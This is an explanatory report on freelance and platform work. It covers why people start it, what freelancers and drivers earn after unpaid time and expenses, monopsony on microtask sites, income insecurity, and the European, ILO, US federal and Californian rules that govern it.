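In July 2023, 80.3 per cent of people who worked mainly as independent contractors told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they preferred that arrangement, while 8.3 per cent wanted a traditional job. Brookings reports that 79 per cent preferred it in 2017. The share who wanted a traditional job was higher among on-call workers (41.6 per cent) and temporary agency workers (27.7 per cent).

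These answers are evidence against the view that people freelance mainly because they can't find a job, but they describe how people feel now, not why they started. A designer who lost her job in 2020 and took on projects to pay the rent may have come to enjoy it by 2023. People who disliked contracting will often have left before the survey, so their answers are missing. The survey also covers current main jobs, so it gives little information about someone who delivers food for two months between jobs.

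### Starting after a lost job

Earlier studies by Koustas and by Jackson found that many people start platform work after a shock such as unemployment. Garin and colleagues used the pandemic to look for the same pattern nationwide. Restaurants and hotels lost much of their business in 2020, while most grocery stores did not. In industries where more workers received unemployment benefits that year, a larger share of employees started platform work in 2020 or 2021. Young workers were the most likely age group both to receive benefits and to start platform work.

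This suggests, but does not prove, that job loss pushed people into platform work. Garin and colleagues have only annual data, so they can't tell whether a waiter started delivering meals before, during or after his time on benefits. Demand for delivery also rose sharply in the same months, and young people may have worried less about catching the virus, so some of them might have signed up even if they had kept their jobs.

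Benefits can also draw people away from this work. In 2020 the US government extended unemployment benefits to self-employed people, who don't normally qualify. Garin and colleagues estimate that this led about 26,000 people to stop platform work, or about 1 per cent of those who did it as their main work. Millions of others started platform work in the same two years.

The number of people doing platform work kept growing slowly to 2023, even after employers were hiring again, which suggests that people were not using it only to get through the crisis. Many left, including 1.2 million who had platform income in 2020 and none in 2021, but others replaced them. Delivery also spread to rural states where ride-hailing had never been common, so many people could do this work for the first time.

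It is less clear that losing a job leads people into skilled freelancing. In 2020, when unemployment soared, there were 8 per cent fewer contractors in professional services than in 2018, and 26 per cent fewer in arts and entertainment. Clients were presumably cutting back too. Someone who lost an office job could start delivering groceries within days, but might have struggled to find a first design client while experienced designers were losing theirs.

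Automation could create a more lasting version of the same difficulty. A pandemic closes restaurants but increases demand for delivery, so a laid-off waiter can look for delivery work. If software takes over most routine translation, a translator who loses her job will probably find less freelance translation work too. She may still start freelancing, but perhaps in another occupation or on a delivery app, or she may take a lower-paid job in a neighbouring field.

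### Technology and the move to self-employment

Most research linking technology directly to self-employment covers the years before ChatGPT. In household surveys that tracked people from year to year in 30 European countries between 2014 and 2019, about 0.8 per cent of employees became solo self-employed in an average year, while about 8 per cent of solo self-employed people took a job. The numbers of people moving each way were roughly similar because there were so many more employees.

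Employees were slightly more likely to become solo self-employed if their occupation's skills overlapped more with recent advances in AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in this overlap, roughly the distance between a typical occupation and the average one, was associated with a 0.05 percentage point rise in the yearly chance of making this move. That rise was about an eighth of the average chance in this estimate's sample.

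AI may have helped people start businesses, or it may have worsened their prospects as employees. The second explanation fits the details better. The link was statistically clear only among people with the least education and among those outside the top fifth of earners. Well-educated and highly paid employees in the same kinds of occupation were more likely to stay in their jobs. If AI had mainly created opportunities, more people should also have started businesses with staff, but there was no clear sign of this overall.

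Solo self-employed people in occupations with more exposure to AI were more likely to move into a job, especially if they had a degree. This also fits poorly with the forecast that technology will draw skilled people out of employment, since graduates, who have the most options, were if anything moving into it.

Older kinds of automation had a different effect. Employees who did a lot of routine manual work were less likely than others to become self-employed, perhaps because they had less money, fewer contacts and fewer skills they could sell on their own. Ciarli (2019) found that increases in research and development (R&D) had a negligible overall effect on whether people became self-employed. Only routine workers in areas where routine jobs were uncommon became more likely to work for themselves as R&D grew.

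Neither result shows what generative AI will do. The European figures are associations, based on rating occupations by AI advances made before tools could write a report or a working program. The pattern also varies by country. In the United States over a similar period, employees more exposed to AI were less likely to start an unincorporated business and more likely to start an incorporated one, which is usually more ambitious.

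## What freelance and platform work pays

The same hourly rate is worth less to a freelancer than to an employee, because the freelancer's rate also has to cover unpaid hours and the benefits an employer would provide. Estimates of freelance pay vary widely, mostly because studies treat unpaid time and expenses differently.

### What a $50 rate is worth as a wage

Suppose an American designer charges $50 an hour on a marketplace. She works 40 hours a week, with six weeks off for holidays and illness, which comes to 1,840 hours a year. A quarter of that time goes on proposals, messages, bookkeeping and revisions she can't bill, which leaves 1,380 billed hours. The marketplace takes 10 per cent of her billings. Her laptop, software and accountant cost $4,100 a year and her health insurance costs $7,000.

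A freelancer also pays both halves of payroll tax. An employee and her employer each pay 7.65 per cent of her wage, but a self-employed person pays 15.3 per cent on 92.35 per cent of her profit.

| The designer's year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1,380 billed hours at $50 | $69,000 |
| Platform fee | −$6,900 |
| Expenses | −$4,100 |
| Both halves of payroll tax | −$8,195 |
| Health insurance | −$7,000 |
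| Left before income tax | $42,805 |

An employee whose employer paid for the same insurance would have as much left on a salary of about $46,350. That salary covers 52 weeks, including the six weeks off, so it comes to $22.28 for each of 2,080 paid hours. To match a $50 hourly wage with the same benefits, the designer would have to charge about $100 an hour.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the equivalent wage.

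| Assumption | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid share of working hours (25%) | 10%: $27.84 | 50%: $13.03 |
| Health insurance ($7,000) | $0: $25.93 | $15,000: $18.12 |
| Weeks of leave (6) | 0: $25.91 | 8: $21.08 |
| Platform fee (10%) | 0%: $25.37 | 15%: $20.74 |
| Expenses ($4,100) | $1,500: $23.45 | $10,000: $19.65 |

Unpaid hours matter most by far. The designer would gain more from cutting her unpaid time to 10 per cent than from paying no platform fee, although freelancers often complain about fees. A beginner with no reviews could easily spend half her time looking for work, and her $50 rate would then be worth a $13 wage. A designer whose husband's employer insures the whole family is much better off than a single designer with the same clients.

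The calculation leaves out pension contributions, which would lower the equivalent wage further. *The Gig Trap* (2025), a Human Rights Watch study of American platform workers, cites government figures showing that private employers spent an average of $40.79 an hour per employee in early 2023, of which $28.76 was wages and the rest benefits. A freelancer would therefore have to charge about 42 per cent more than the average wage to cover average benefits, even if she had no expenses and spent no unpaid time looking for work.

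### Drivers and couriers after expenses

Drivers aren't paid for the time they spend waiting for rides or driving back from remote drop-offs, and they wear out their own cars. *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) measured both with records from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their trips and earnings. The records cover 1,088 drivers who worked at least ten hours over two weeks in January 2022, in Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Seattle. Records from the delivery app DoorDash lacked shift times, so the results for pay after expenses come from only 434 drivers.

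Jacobs and colleagues calculated hourly earnings over the whole shift, including waiting time, and subtracted 58.5 cents a mile for the car, the US tax authority's rate at the time. They then worked out the wage that would leave an employee equally well off, given the payroll taxes and legally required benefits an employer would have covered.

| Median hourly pay with tips, January 2022 | After expenses | Equivalent wage |
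|---|---|---|
| Passenger drivers, California | $9.09 | $7.63 |
| Passenger drivers, other three cities | $12.94 | $11.14 |
| Couriers, California | $13.62 | $11.43 |
| Couriers, other three cities | $9.87 | $8.36 |

Most drivers earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, which ranged from $14.25 to $17.27 an hour in these cities. Couriers depended heavily on tips. Outside California, the median courier earned 48 cents an hour after expenses, excluding tips.

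The companies object to the mileage rate, arguing that most drivers would own a car anyway, so only running costs such as fuel and maintenance should count. Proposition 22, the 2020 California ballot measure that the companies sponsored, set the rate at 30 cents a mile. At that rate, California couriers earned $17.12 an hour with tips, equivalent to a wage of $14.37. The choice of rate matters even more for the state's passenger drivers. They drove a median of 24 miles for each hour of work, so the difference between the two rates is about $7 an hour.

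The companies' rate suits a teacher who drives the family car on Saturday evenings, but it is much too low for someone who bought a car for the work and will wear it out in four years. Jacobs and colleagues defend the higher rate by pointing out that people who drove at least 20 hours a week made most of the trips. But heavy drivers make more trips each, so they are a smaller share of drivers than of trips, and only 26 per cent of passenger drivers and 12 per cent of couriers worked full time. The best rate for the typical driver is probably between the two.

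Two 2020 studies of Seattle passenger drivers show how much estimates of hourly pay depend on how expenses and waiting time are counted. Both found that drivers grossed about $23 an hour when all waiting time counted. One study, which Reich co-wrote, subtracted expenses of 55 cents a mile and put net pay at $11.43 an hour. The other, which used data from Uber and Lyft, subtracted 19 cents a mile, left out waiting that didn't end in a ride, and put net pay at $23.25.

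Better data from the companies would not settle the argument over drivers' pay. Research that Uber commissioned in 2016 estimated that drivers earned $11.88 to $16.41 an hour after expenses. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, calculated in 2018 that Uber drivers averaged $11.77 an hour after fees and vehicle costs, compared with $32.06 in wages and benefits for the average private-sector worker. A study using Chicago's city records for 2021 found that drivers received $27.02 an hour, or $12.72 after expenses and payroll taxes, which was below the city's $15 minimum wage.

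### The Texas survey

The lowest well-known estimate comes from *The Gig Trap*, for which Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 drivers and couriers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. They reported spending an average of 40 per cent of their working hours waiting, and received $16.90 an hour including tips. Deducting vehicle expenses at the IRS mileage rate left $7.53. Deducting another $2.41 for the benefits an employer would typically provide left $5.12, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

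The last step is the weakest because it uses the average benefits of all private-sector employees, including well-insured engineers and managers, while a minimum-wage job in Texas might come with no health insurance. If the employer paid only its half of payroll tax, the equivalent wage would be about $7. The arithmetic is also slightly off, because average benefits were 29.5 per cent of pay, and that share of $7.53 is $2.22. By either calculation, these workers earned less than the minimum wage for employees.

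Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the survey doesn't represent Texas drivers in general. An association that campaigns for drivers recruited participants through flyers, social media and local organisers, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to take part. Human Rights Watch also couldn't verify what the workers reported. It asked seven companies for pay data, and none provided any. Lyft replied that app work gives people flexibility that ordinary jobs don't.

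One Instacart shopper in Houston kept records of more than 1,500 orders over 126 weeks. Before car expenses, she averaged $25.84 per hour of shopping and delivering, but $14.89 per hour when she included the time she spent waiting.

Several cities and states have since raised pay by law. New York, for example, set a minimum of $19.56 an hour before tips for restaurant couriers in April 2024, so the older figures no longer apply in every city. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) reports similar complaints from outside the United States.

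### What online freelancers earn in Serbia

Online freelancers have no car to pay for, but they compete with people in much cheaper countries. Serbia has long supplied an unusual number of online freelancers. A 2015 World Bank report, cited in *Web Labour Market of Serbia* (Arandarenko and Trentini, 2026), put them at 2.6 per cent of its workforce, one of the highest shares in the world.

A Belgrade research centre tracks these freelancers' profiles on the main platforms in a series called Gigmetar. In May 2026 the freelancers asked for an average of $23.90 an hour, compared with $27 in Western Europe (Gigmetar, 2026). Those in professional services asked for around $30, and those in data entry and administrative support asked for about $13.

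These rates look high by Serbian standards. At 176 hours a month, a data entry worker would make $2,258 before tax and a professional services worker $5,466. The average wage in Serbia in 2025 was €1,447 a month, or roughly $1,600.

Few freelancers get that many hours, though. Gigmetar's *Gig Workers in the Region* found that only 37.1 per cent of Serbian freelancers were working on a project when it measured them. Gigmetar's rates are also the prices freelancers post on their profiles, not what clients pay them. If everyone with a project worked full time at the average posted rate and the rest earned nothing, Serbian freelancers would average about $1,560 a month before tax, slightly less than the average wage. The true figure is probably lower, since many projects take only a few hours a week.

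In Gigmetar's 2026 data, cumulative earnings averaged $22,277 for men and $11,946 for women. The overall average was about $18,600, which is less than one year of the average Serbian wage. The typical freelancer has probably earned less than that, because a few very high earners can raise the average a lot. However, some people use the platforms only for extra money, and some move good clients off them, which these totals would miss.

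Freelancers' asking rates in Serbia rose for three years, then fell 2.3 per cent in the six months to October 2025. Gigmetar (2025) also found that 13 per cent of the country's freelancers had left Upwork by then. By May 2026 the number of freelancers had grown again, by 4 per cent, and rates had levelled off. However, the number grew fastest in data entry, the worst-paid category, where it rose by a quarter while rates fell by almost 5 per cent.

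Gigmetar attributes the flat rates partly to general uncertainty and partly to competition from countries such as India and Pakistan, where freelancers charge less. Better local jobs may also have drawn people away from the platforms. The average Serbian wage almost tripled in euros between 2014 and 2025, so employers can now more easily match a freelance rate that looked excellent a decade ago.

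The number of freelancers on Upwork across south-east Europe rose by 14.2 per cent in the latest six months, but the share with a project fell from 34.9 to 28.4 per cent, so about 7 per cent fewer people had work. Asking rates rose by 4.4 per cent, but a freelancer who advertises $25 an hour may earn nothing.

The same gap between having a profile and having work exists worldwide. *How Many Online Workers Are There in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimated that freelance platforms had 163 million registered profiles. Fewer than 20 million had ever led to any work, and at most about 5 million had led to ten projects or $1,000 in earnings.

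### How clients can pay less without losing workers

In theory, competition should protect workers from very low offers. If a client pays less than the work is worth, another can offer slightly more and hire the worker. Economists call a buyer's power to hold down wages monopsony. The simplest example is a town with one factory, and one might expect monopsony to disappear on a website where thousands of clients compete.

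Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, found that clients on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a microtask site, have a great deal of monopsony power, meaning they can hold down pay without losing many workers. They measured the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage change in the number of willing workers when a client changes its pay by 1 per cent. In a perfectly competitive market the figure would be enormous, because even a small pay cut would drive everyone away. They found about 0.1, so a client that cut its pay by 10 per cent would lose only about 1 per cent of its workers.

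An earlier version of the paper, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), explains how the researchers reached this number. They collected hundreds of thousands of batches of tasks from the site and recorded how long each stayed up before workers had taken every task in it. If pay mattered a lot, better-paid batches should fill much faster. Because better-paid tasks are often harder too, a simple comparison would be misleading, so the researchers trained a model to predict each batch's pay and duration from its description, size, time limit and other details. They then tested whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. The effect was small, with an elasticity of 0.08.

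They checked this against five experiments in which other researchers had varied pay at random. In three, workers browsing as usual saw different pay for the same task, and the combined elasticity was 0.06. The other two offered workers who had already accepted a task a random bonus to continue, and gave elasticities of 0.1 to 0.5. The similarity of the results from such different methods is reassuring.

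A low elasticity gives clients a strong reason to pay little. Suppose a task is worth *v* to a client, which pays *w*. Its profit is (*v* − *w*) times the number of workers it attracts. If the elasticity of labour supply is *η*, the most profitable wage is

*w* = *v* × *η* / (1 + *η*).

With a labor supply elasticity of 0.1, the most profitable wage for the client is one eleventh of the task's value, or 10 cents for a task worth $1.10. If that wage attracts 100 workers, the client makes a profit of $100. Doubling the pay to 20 cents would attract only about 107 workers and reduce the profit to about $96. With an elasticity of 4, the most profitable wage would be 88 cents.

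The formula shows the least that competition would force clients to pay, but they may pay more. Some academics who use the site pay more because they think it is fair, and a client in a hurry may pay more to get those extra seven workers.

Dube and colleagues suggest two reasons why clients can hold down pay even when there are many of them. Workers may strongly prefer certain tasks, so someone who likes tagging photographs will keep doing it even if transcribing receipts pays more. Or it may take too much effort to work out which task pays best. Some tasks take less than a minute and pay as little as a cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary of the research, so comparing them carefully would take more time than it saved. An AI agent that compared tasks for workers could raise their pay if effort is the main reason, but it would help much less if the main reason is preference.

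The result applies much less clearly to a designer on Upwork, who sets her own price, can negotiate, and has good reason to spend an hour comparing two month-long projects. Drivers are in a weaker position. Two companies dominate American ride-hailing and four dominate delivery, and Jacobs and colleagues argue that these companies also know enough about each driver to tailor their offers to what that driver will accept.

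### What flexible hours are worth

Low pay might still be a fair deal for someone who badly wants to choose her own hours. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate what this flexibility is worth, using Uber's hourly records of when its drivers worked and what they earned. They estimated the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times, and how much that minimum varied from hour to hour. A driver's surplus is the difference between what she earns and that minimum.

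A mother might be willing to drive for $10 an hour while her children are at school, but for no less than $30 an hour in the evening. If driving pays $20 an hour, she can work only in the daytime and earn a surplus of $10 an hour over the least she would accept. On a fixed shift split evenly between the two periods, she would lose $10 in each evening hour, which would cancel out her daytime surplus. Chen and colleagues estimated that drivers' surplus was more than twice what it would have been under less flexible arrangements.

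That is good evidence that flexibility matters a lot to people who already drive for Uber. But people who don't care about it are less likely to become drivers, or to stay, so we can't use the estimate to say what flexibility is worth to other workers. Two of the four authors had also worked for Uber. Surplus also isn't money that drivers can spend. The mother benefits from her free evenings, but she earns only the $20, minus the cost of her car.

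In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) studied applicants for ordinary jobs. While recruiting for a real call centre, they asked applicants to choose between two versions of the job with different schedules and randomly varied pay. Most applicants would not take lower pay to set their own hours, though a minority valued this highly. On average, applicants would give up 8 per cent of their pay to work from home and 20 per cent to avoid a schedule that the employer could change at a week's notice.

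The two studies are compatible, because people who place a high value on choosing their hours are most likely to drive for Uber. But the call centre applicants are more relevant to the forecast that freelance networks will replace many jobs. Freelancing has already attracted many of the people who most want its flexibility, so it would now have to attract people who are content with a regular schedule.

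Working from home narrows the pay gap only slightly. If the designer valued it as much as the average applicant does, her equivalent wage of $22.28 would be as attractive as $24.22 in an office. Many employees can now work from home too, so it gives freelancers less of an advantage than it did in 2017.

### Professionals who earn more on their own

In Upwork's 2025 survey of skilled American knowledge workers, people who only freelanced reported a median income of $85,000, compared with $80,000 for full-time employees. This difference alone doesn't show that employees would be better off freelancing.

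But an employer paying an $80,000 salary also pays $6,120 in payroll tax and, on the assumptions used for the designer, $7,000 for health insurance. A freelancer would need about $93,000 after expenses to match that, so on these figures the median freelancer falls short.

The sample probably also overstates what freelancers earn. A designer who tried freelancing for a year, earned $25,000 and went back to a job would appear in the survey as an employee. Upwork's 2026 survey also left out people who earned less than a set minimum, and if the 2025 one did the same, it excluded the least successful freelancers. The result shows that an established, highly skilled freelancer can earn roughly what an employee does, but it is weak evidence of what an average employee would earn after switching.

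Tax records also include unsuccessful freelancers. Bernhardt, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Contracting, Self-Employment, and Gig Work*, examined Californian tax returns for 2016 and found that low earners were the most likely to depend mainly or entirely on independent work. Some may have worked only a few hours a week, but tax returns don't show hours. The self-employed also have more opportunity to hide income or overstate expenses to reduce their tax. These problems make independent workers look poorer than they are, but the distortion would have to be very large to explain why this group looks so different from Upwork's respondents.

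### How many households could live on it

Human Rights Watch cites an MIT estimate that an American couple with two children needed about $25 an hour from each parent in 2022. Under the assumptions used earlier, a freelancer would have to charge $55 an hour to earn the same, or $82 if half her working time was unpaid. Experienced programmers and consultants often charge that much, but a client who can find a competent designer in Belgrade for $24 an hour has little reason to pay these rates for routine work.

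At $55 an hour, she would bill clients about $75,800 a year. Upwork's clients spend about $3.7 billion a year at their latest quarterly pace. Even if all of it went to Americans, it would support about 48,000 freelancers billing that much. Upwork would need to be more than thirty times its present size to support 1 per cent of American workers at this level. The largest marketplaces are therefore far from replacing regular jobs. Freelancing as a whole is not limited to these numbers, because the same money would support more freelancers in Serbia and many freelancers find clients without a marketplace.

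Higher rates would help freelancers but give firms less reason to hire them. An employee on $50 an hour costs her firm about $123,000 a year, or $67 for each hour she is at work, including payroll tax, insurance and equipment. A freelancer has to charge about $100 an hour to be equally well off. Ignoring management costs, the firm saves money by hiring the freelancer only if the employee would be idle for at least a third of her time at work.

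If better matching cut the freelancer's unpaid time from 25 to 10 per cent of her hours, she could charge $83 and be just as well off. The firm would then gain from hiring her if its employee would be idle a fifth of the time. Many more jobs would meet that condition, so faster matching could make freelancing competitive without making freelancers poorer. Replacing an employee who is busy all year, though, would still save the firm money only if the freelancer accepted less than the job pays.

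## How secure freelance work is and whether law can change that

A freelancer and an employee who earn the same amount over a year can face very different risks. A regular job usually comes with steady pay, notice of dismissal, unemployment insurance, sick pay, a pension, training and easier access to credit, and in the United States it often includes health insurance. A freelancer has to find a substitute for each, and some are much harder to replace than others.

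### Income from month to month

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper's only client pays her $5,000 a month and has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any given month. If she instead has five clients who pay $1,000 each, and each is as likely to leave, independently of the others, her chance of losing her whole income in a month falls from 10 per cent to one in 100,000. But her chance of losing at least one client is 41 per cent. Having several clients can protect her from losing all her income better than a single employer would, though she will often lose some of it.

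Having five clients protects a freelance bookkeeper only if they leave for unrelated reasons. In a recession, or after the release of software that does routine bookkeeping well, all five could leave within a few months.

Employees' incomes also vary considerably. *Paychecks, Paydays, and the Online Platform Economy* (JPMorgan Chase Institute, 2016) used customers' bank records and found that 55 per cent of people had incomes that changed by more than 30 per cent from month to month. Platform work often reduced these swings. In months when people earned money from labour platforms such as Uber, their other income was 14 per cent lower, and the platform earnings roughly made up the difference. Most of these people had another source of income, so the finding is weak evidence about how full-time freelancers manage when their earnings fall.

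American employers can generally dismiss employees without notice, although large ones normally have to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff. Much of Europe requires weeks or months of notice. A freelancer gets whatever notice her contract provides.

### Insurance, savings and credit

According to National Law Review, American independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance. Unemployment insurance is particularly hard to extend to them. An insurer can check whether an employer dismissed someone, but it can't easily tell whether a freelancer couldn't find work or chose not to work. Most freelancers rely on savings to get through slow months and short illnesses. They can buy insurance against a long illness, but many don't.

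The gap in health cover is smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 75 per cent of American independent contractors had health insurance from some source in 2017, compared with 84 per cent of workers in traditional arrangements. Many contractors buy their own or have cover through a spouse. In countries where taxes pay for health care, this gap mostly disappears.

Pensions show how much employees gain when their employer makes the arrangements. Since 2012 British employers have had to enrol most of their staff in a pension automatically, and the share of private-sector employees with a workplace pension has roughly doubled, to more than 80 per cent. The requirement does not cover the self-employed, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research group, found in 2020 that the share of them saving in a private pension had fallen from 48 per cent in 1998 to 16 per cent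 in 2018. Some may be relying on property or the sale of a business instead, though freelancers such as translators usually have no business to sell.

A freelancer usually pays for her own training and loses income while she trains. A 40-hour course that costs $600 may also cost her $2,000 in lost work at $50 an hour. Freelancers also find it harder to borrow. American mortgage lenders typically ask self-employed people for two years of tax returns and base the loan on their profit, so the expenses a freelancer deducts to reduce her tax also reduce the mortgage she can get.

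### What a platform can take away

A freelancer who finds her clients through one marketplace also depends on a company that can close her account but is not her employer. Most of the evidence on closures comes from drivers and couriers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the workers in Human Rights Watch's Texas survey said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those later cleared their names. The survey was small and unrepresentative, so the true rate could be quite different. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

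A platform can also reduce someone's work without closing their account. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A skill marketplace could similarly reduce a designer's work by moving her from the first page of search results to the fourth, and she might notice only that clients had stopped inviting her to apply.

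Ratings make it expensive for freelancers to leave a marketplace. A designer with 80 good reviews on Upwork who moves to Fiverr starts with none. If she has to charge $35 an hour instead of $50 for her first 300 hours there, moving costs her $4,500. If she bills $69,000 a year, Upwork could raise its fee by six percentage points, or $4,140 a year, and she would still lose less by staying another year. She could protect herself by taking good clients off the site, but Upwork's terms have long required freelancers and clients who meet there to keep making payments through it for two years, unless the client pays a fee to leave.

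### The European directive

About 43 million people in the European Union work through platforms. The Platform Work Directive, which EU governments adopted in October 2024, is the most ambitious attempt so far to give them more security. Each member state has to achieve the directive's goals through its own laws.

Its best-known rule is a presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Without such a rule, a courier who wants the minimum wage may have to prove in court that he is an employee, even though the company holds most of the records. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as a contractor, so the presumption should leave most workers' status unchanged.

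A designer who sets her own prices and chooses her clients would probably remain self-employed. She would gain more from the directive's rules on automated management, which also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. A platform has to tell her how its systems judge her work, and only a human may decide to suspend her or close her account. She also gains the right to take her ratings and reviews with her, but other marketplaces don't have to display them and may have good reason not to trust them.

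Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had already said his country would be late.

The delay matters because workers can't use a directive against a private company until their country puts it into national law, though they can use it against the state, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains. A courier in Paris therefore can't rely on the directive's presumption in a dispute with a delivery app. French judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but French law presumes that registered platform workers are independent. The courier could sue the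 French state for damages, but that would take years.

The Commission can take countries that miss the directive's deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. The Commission has taken about a year and a half on average to handle such cases before they reach the court. Many countries will probably put the directive into law eventually, but in December 2026 most European platform workers have only the protection that national law already gave them. That protection can be substantial. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines.

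### The global treaty

The International Labour Organization adopted its platform-work treaty, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) is an early legal analysis of the treaty. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and tends to read ambiguous passages in workers' favour.

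The convention is broad enough to cover most freelancers on skill marketplaces, although it excludes sites that only carry advertisements. But it gives self-employed people much weaker financial protection than employees. Governments must ensure that platform employees earn at least the minimum wage, excluding tips, but only have to consider doing the same for the self-employed. Platform workers must also have access to social security on terms no worse than those for other workers with the same employment status. In a country where freelancers have no unemployment insurance, platform freelancers could therefore still have none.

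It does more about account closures. A worker can ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that seriously harms her access to work, and for a review if the platform withholds her pay or suspends her. De Stefano argues that a person has to carry out this review, though the text requires only "appropriate human involvement".

Online freelancers could also benefit from a rule about which country's law applies. Suppose an American marketplace withholds $900 from a programmer in Belgrade, and its contract sends every dispute to a court in California. Pursuing the claim would cost her more than she is owed. The ILO convention gives preference to the law of the country where the person works, and requires easy access to a fair way of settling disputes. It allows exceptions, however, and Garcia (2026), in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, notes that countries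 still have to ratify it and put it into national law.

### Who counts as a contractor in the United States

American federal policy is moving the other way. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Rule* (2026), announced on 19 November, replaces the 2024 test for whether federal minimum wage and overtime law covers a worker. It is due to take effect on 22 January 2027. The new test examines "economic reality", meaning whether someone is in business for herself or depends on a potential employer for work.

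The 2024 rule considered all the circumstances together. According to a law firm's analysis in WisBusiness, *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026), the new rule gives most weight to two "core" factors: how much the company controls the work, and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss. An illustrator might work 30 hours a week for the same publisher for three years, but set her own prices and hours and have other clients. Both core factors suggest that she is a contractor, so the length of the relationship is less likely to make her an employee than it was under the 2024 rule.

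The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, says the rule will let companies hire contractors with confidence. That could increase the number of freelancers without making any of them more secure. But this is the third version of the test since 2021. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Labor argued that giving extra weight to two core factors conflicted with long-standing court decisions, but it now says a similar rule is consistent with them. A firm planning its workforce for the next decade can't count on this version lasting. The rule also leaves tax law and state law unchanged.

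California has a much stricter test. Since January 2020, the state has generally treated a worker as an employee unless the hiring company can show that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A newspaper would struggle to show that a freelance reporter's work is outside its usual business, and the state soon added exemptions for writers and many other professionals.

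Strict tests of who counts as an employee might lead firms to stop hiring freelancers instead of giving them jobs. Palagashvili, Suarez and colleagues (2024) found that in occupations not exempt from California's law, self-employment fell by 10.5 per cent and total employment by 4.4 per cent. If firms had turned contractors into employees, total employment should have stayed about the same. But the law took effect two months before the pandemic, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the state's lockdowns. The researchers worked with the Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation.

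### Proposition 22 and city pay floors

App companies responded to California's test with Proposition 22, which keeps app drivers as contractors but gives them some benefits. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024, and a 2025 law lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively while remaining contractors.

Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a job and completing it. Drivers who spend 40 per cent of their time waiting for jobs, as the Texas drivers reported doing, are guaranteed 72 per cent of the minimum wage for each hour on the app, plus a payment for mileage. They get the full health insurance subsidy if they average 25 hours a week on jobs, which would take them about 42 hours on the app. Those who average 15 hours a week on jobs get half the subsidy.

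Proposition 22's effect on pay is hard to measure. In Jacobs and colleagues' records, California's couriers earned more than those elsewhere and its passenger drivers earned less, but the cities differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to the law.

Better evidence comes from Seattle, which set a minimum payment for each delivery in January 2024. *Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) found that pay per delivery rose, although smaller tips offset part of the increase. Established drivers then completed fewer deliveries and spent more time waiting. Their monthly earnings did not change, and they were no more likely to quit. Higher pay per delivery attracts more drivers, and if the platform lets them all log on, they split the same number of orders until the gain is gone.

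New York's pay floor for restaurant couriers also covers waiting time. The city reported that couriers' hourly earnings in early 2024 were more than 50% higher than a year earlier, and that the number of deliveries had grown. The city only compared the periods before and after the change, so deliveries might have grown even faster without the floor. Having to pay for waiting time gives apps a strong reason to limit how many couriers can log on, and couriers complained that they could no longer work when they wanted.

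The results from the two cities suggest that a pay floor is more likely to raise earnings if it covers waiting time, but that workers then lose some of their freedom to choose their hours, which makes the work more like a job with shifts. Neither floor covers designers or programmers, and it would be difficult to write one that did. A city can define a delivery, but a fair minimum for a logo depends on how long the designer takes and how good the logo is.

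### Benefits that move with the worker

Some reformers want to keep contract work flexible but attach benefits to the worker instead of the job. In *Shared Security, Shared Growth*, Hanauer and Rolf (2015), an investor and a union leader, proposed that every company a person works for should pay into her benefits account in proportion to the hours she works for it. If she split her time equally among four clients, each would pay a quarter of her sick pay and pension contributions.

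Germany has run a public insurance scheme for freelance artists, writers and designers since 1983. They pay half the cost of their health, long-term care and pension insurance, as employees do. A levy on the companies that buy their work covers about 30 per cent, and taxpayers cover the other 20 per cent. The levy is around 5 per cent of the freelancer's fee, so it probably puts off few clients. The scheme is strong evidence that benefits don't have to come from an employer. But it relies on compulsory contributions and a subsidy, and it doesn't insure freelancers against running out of work.

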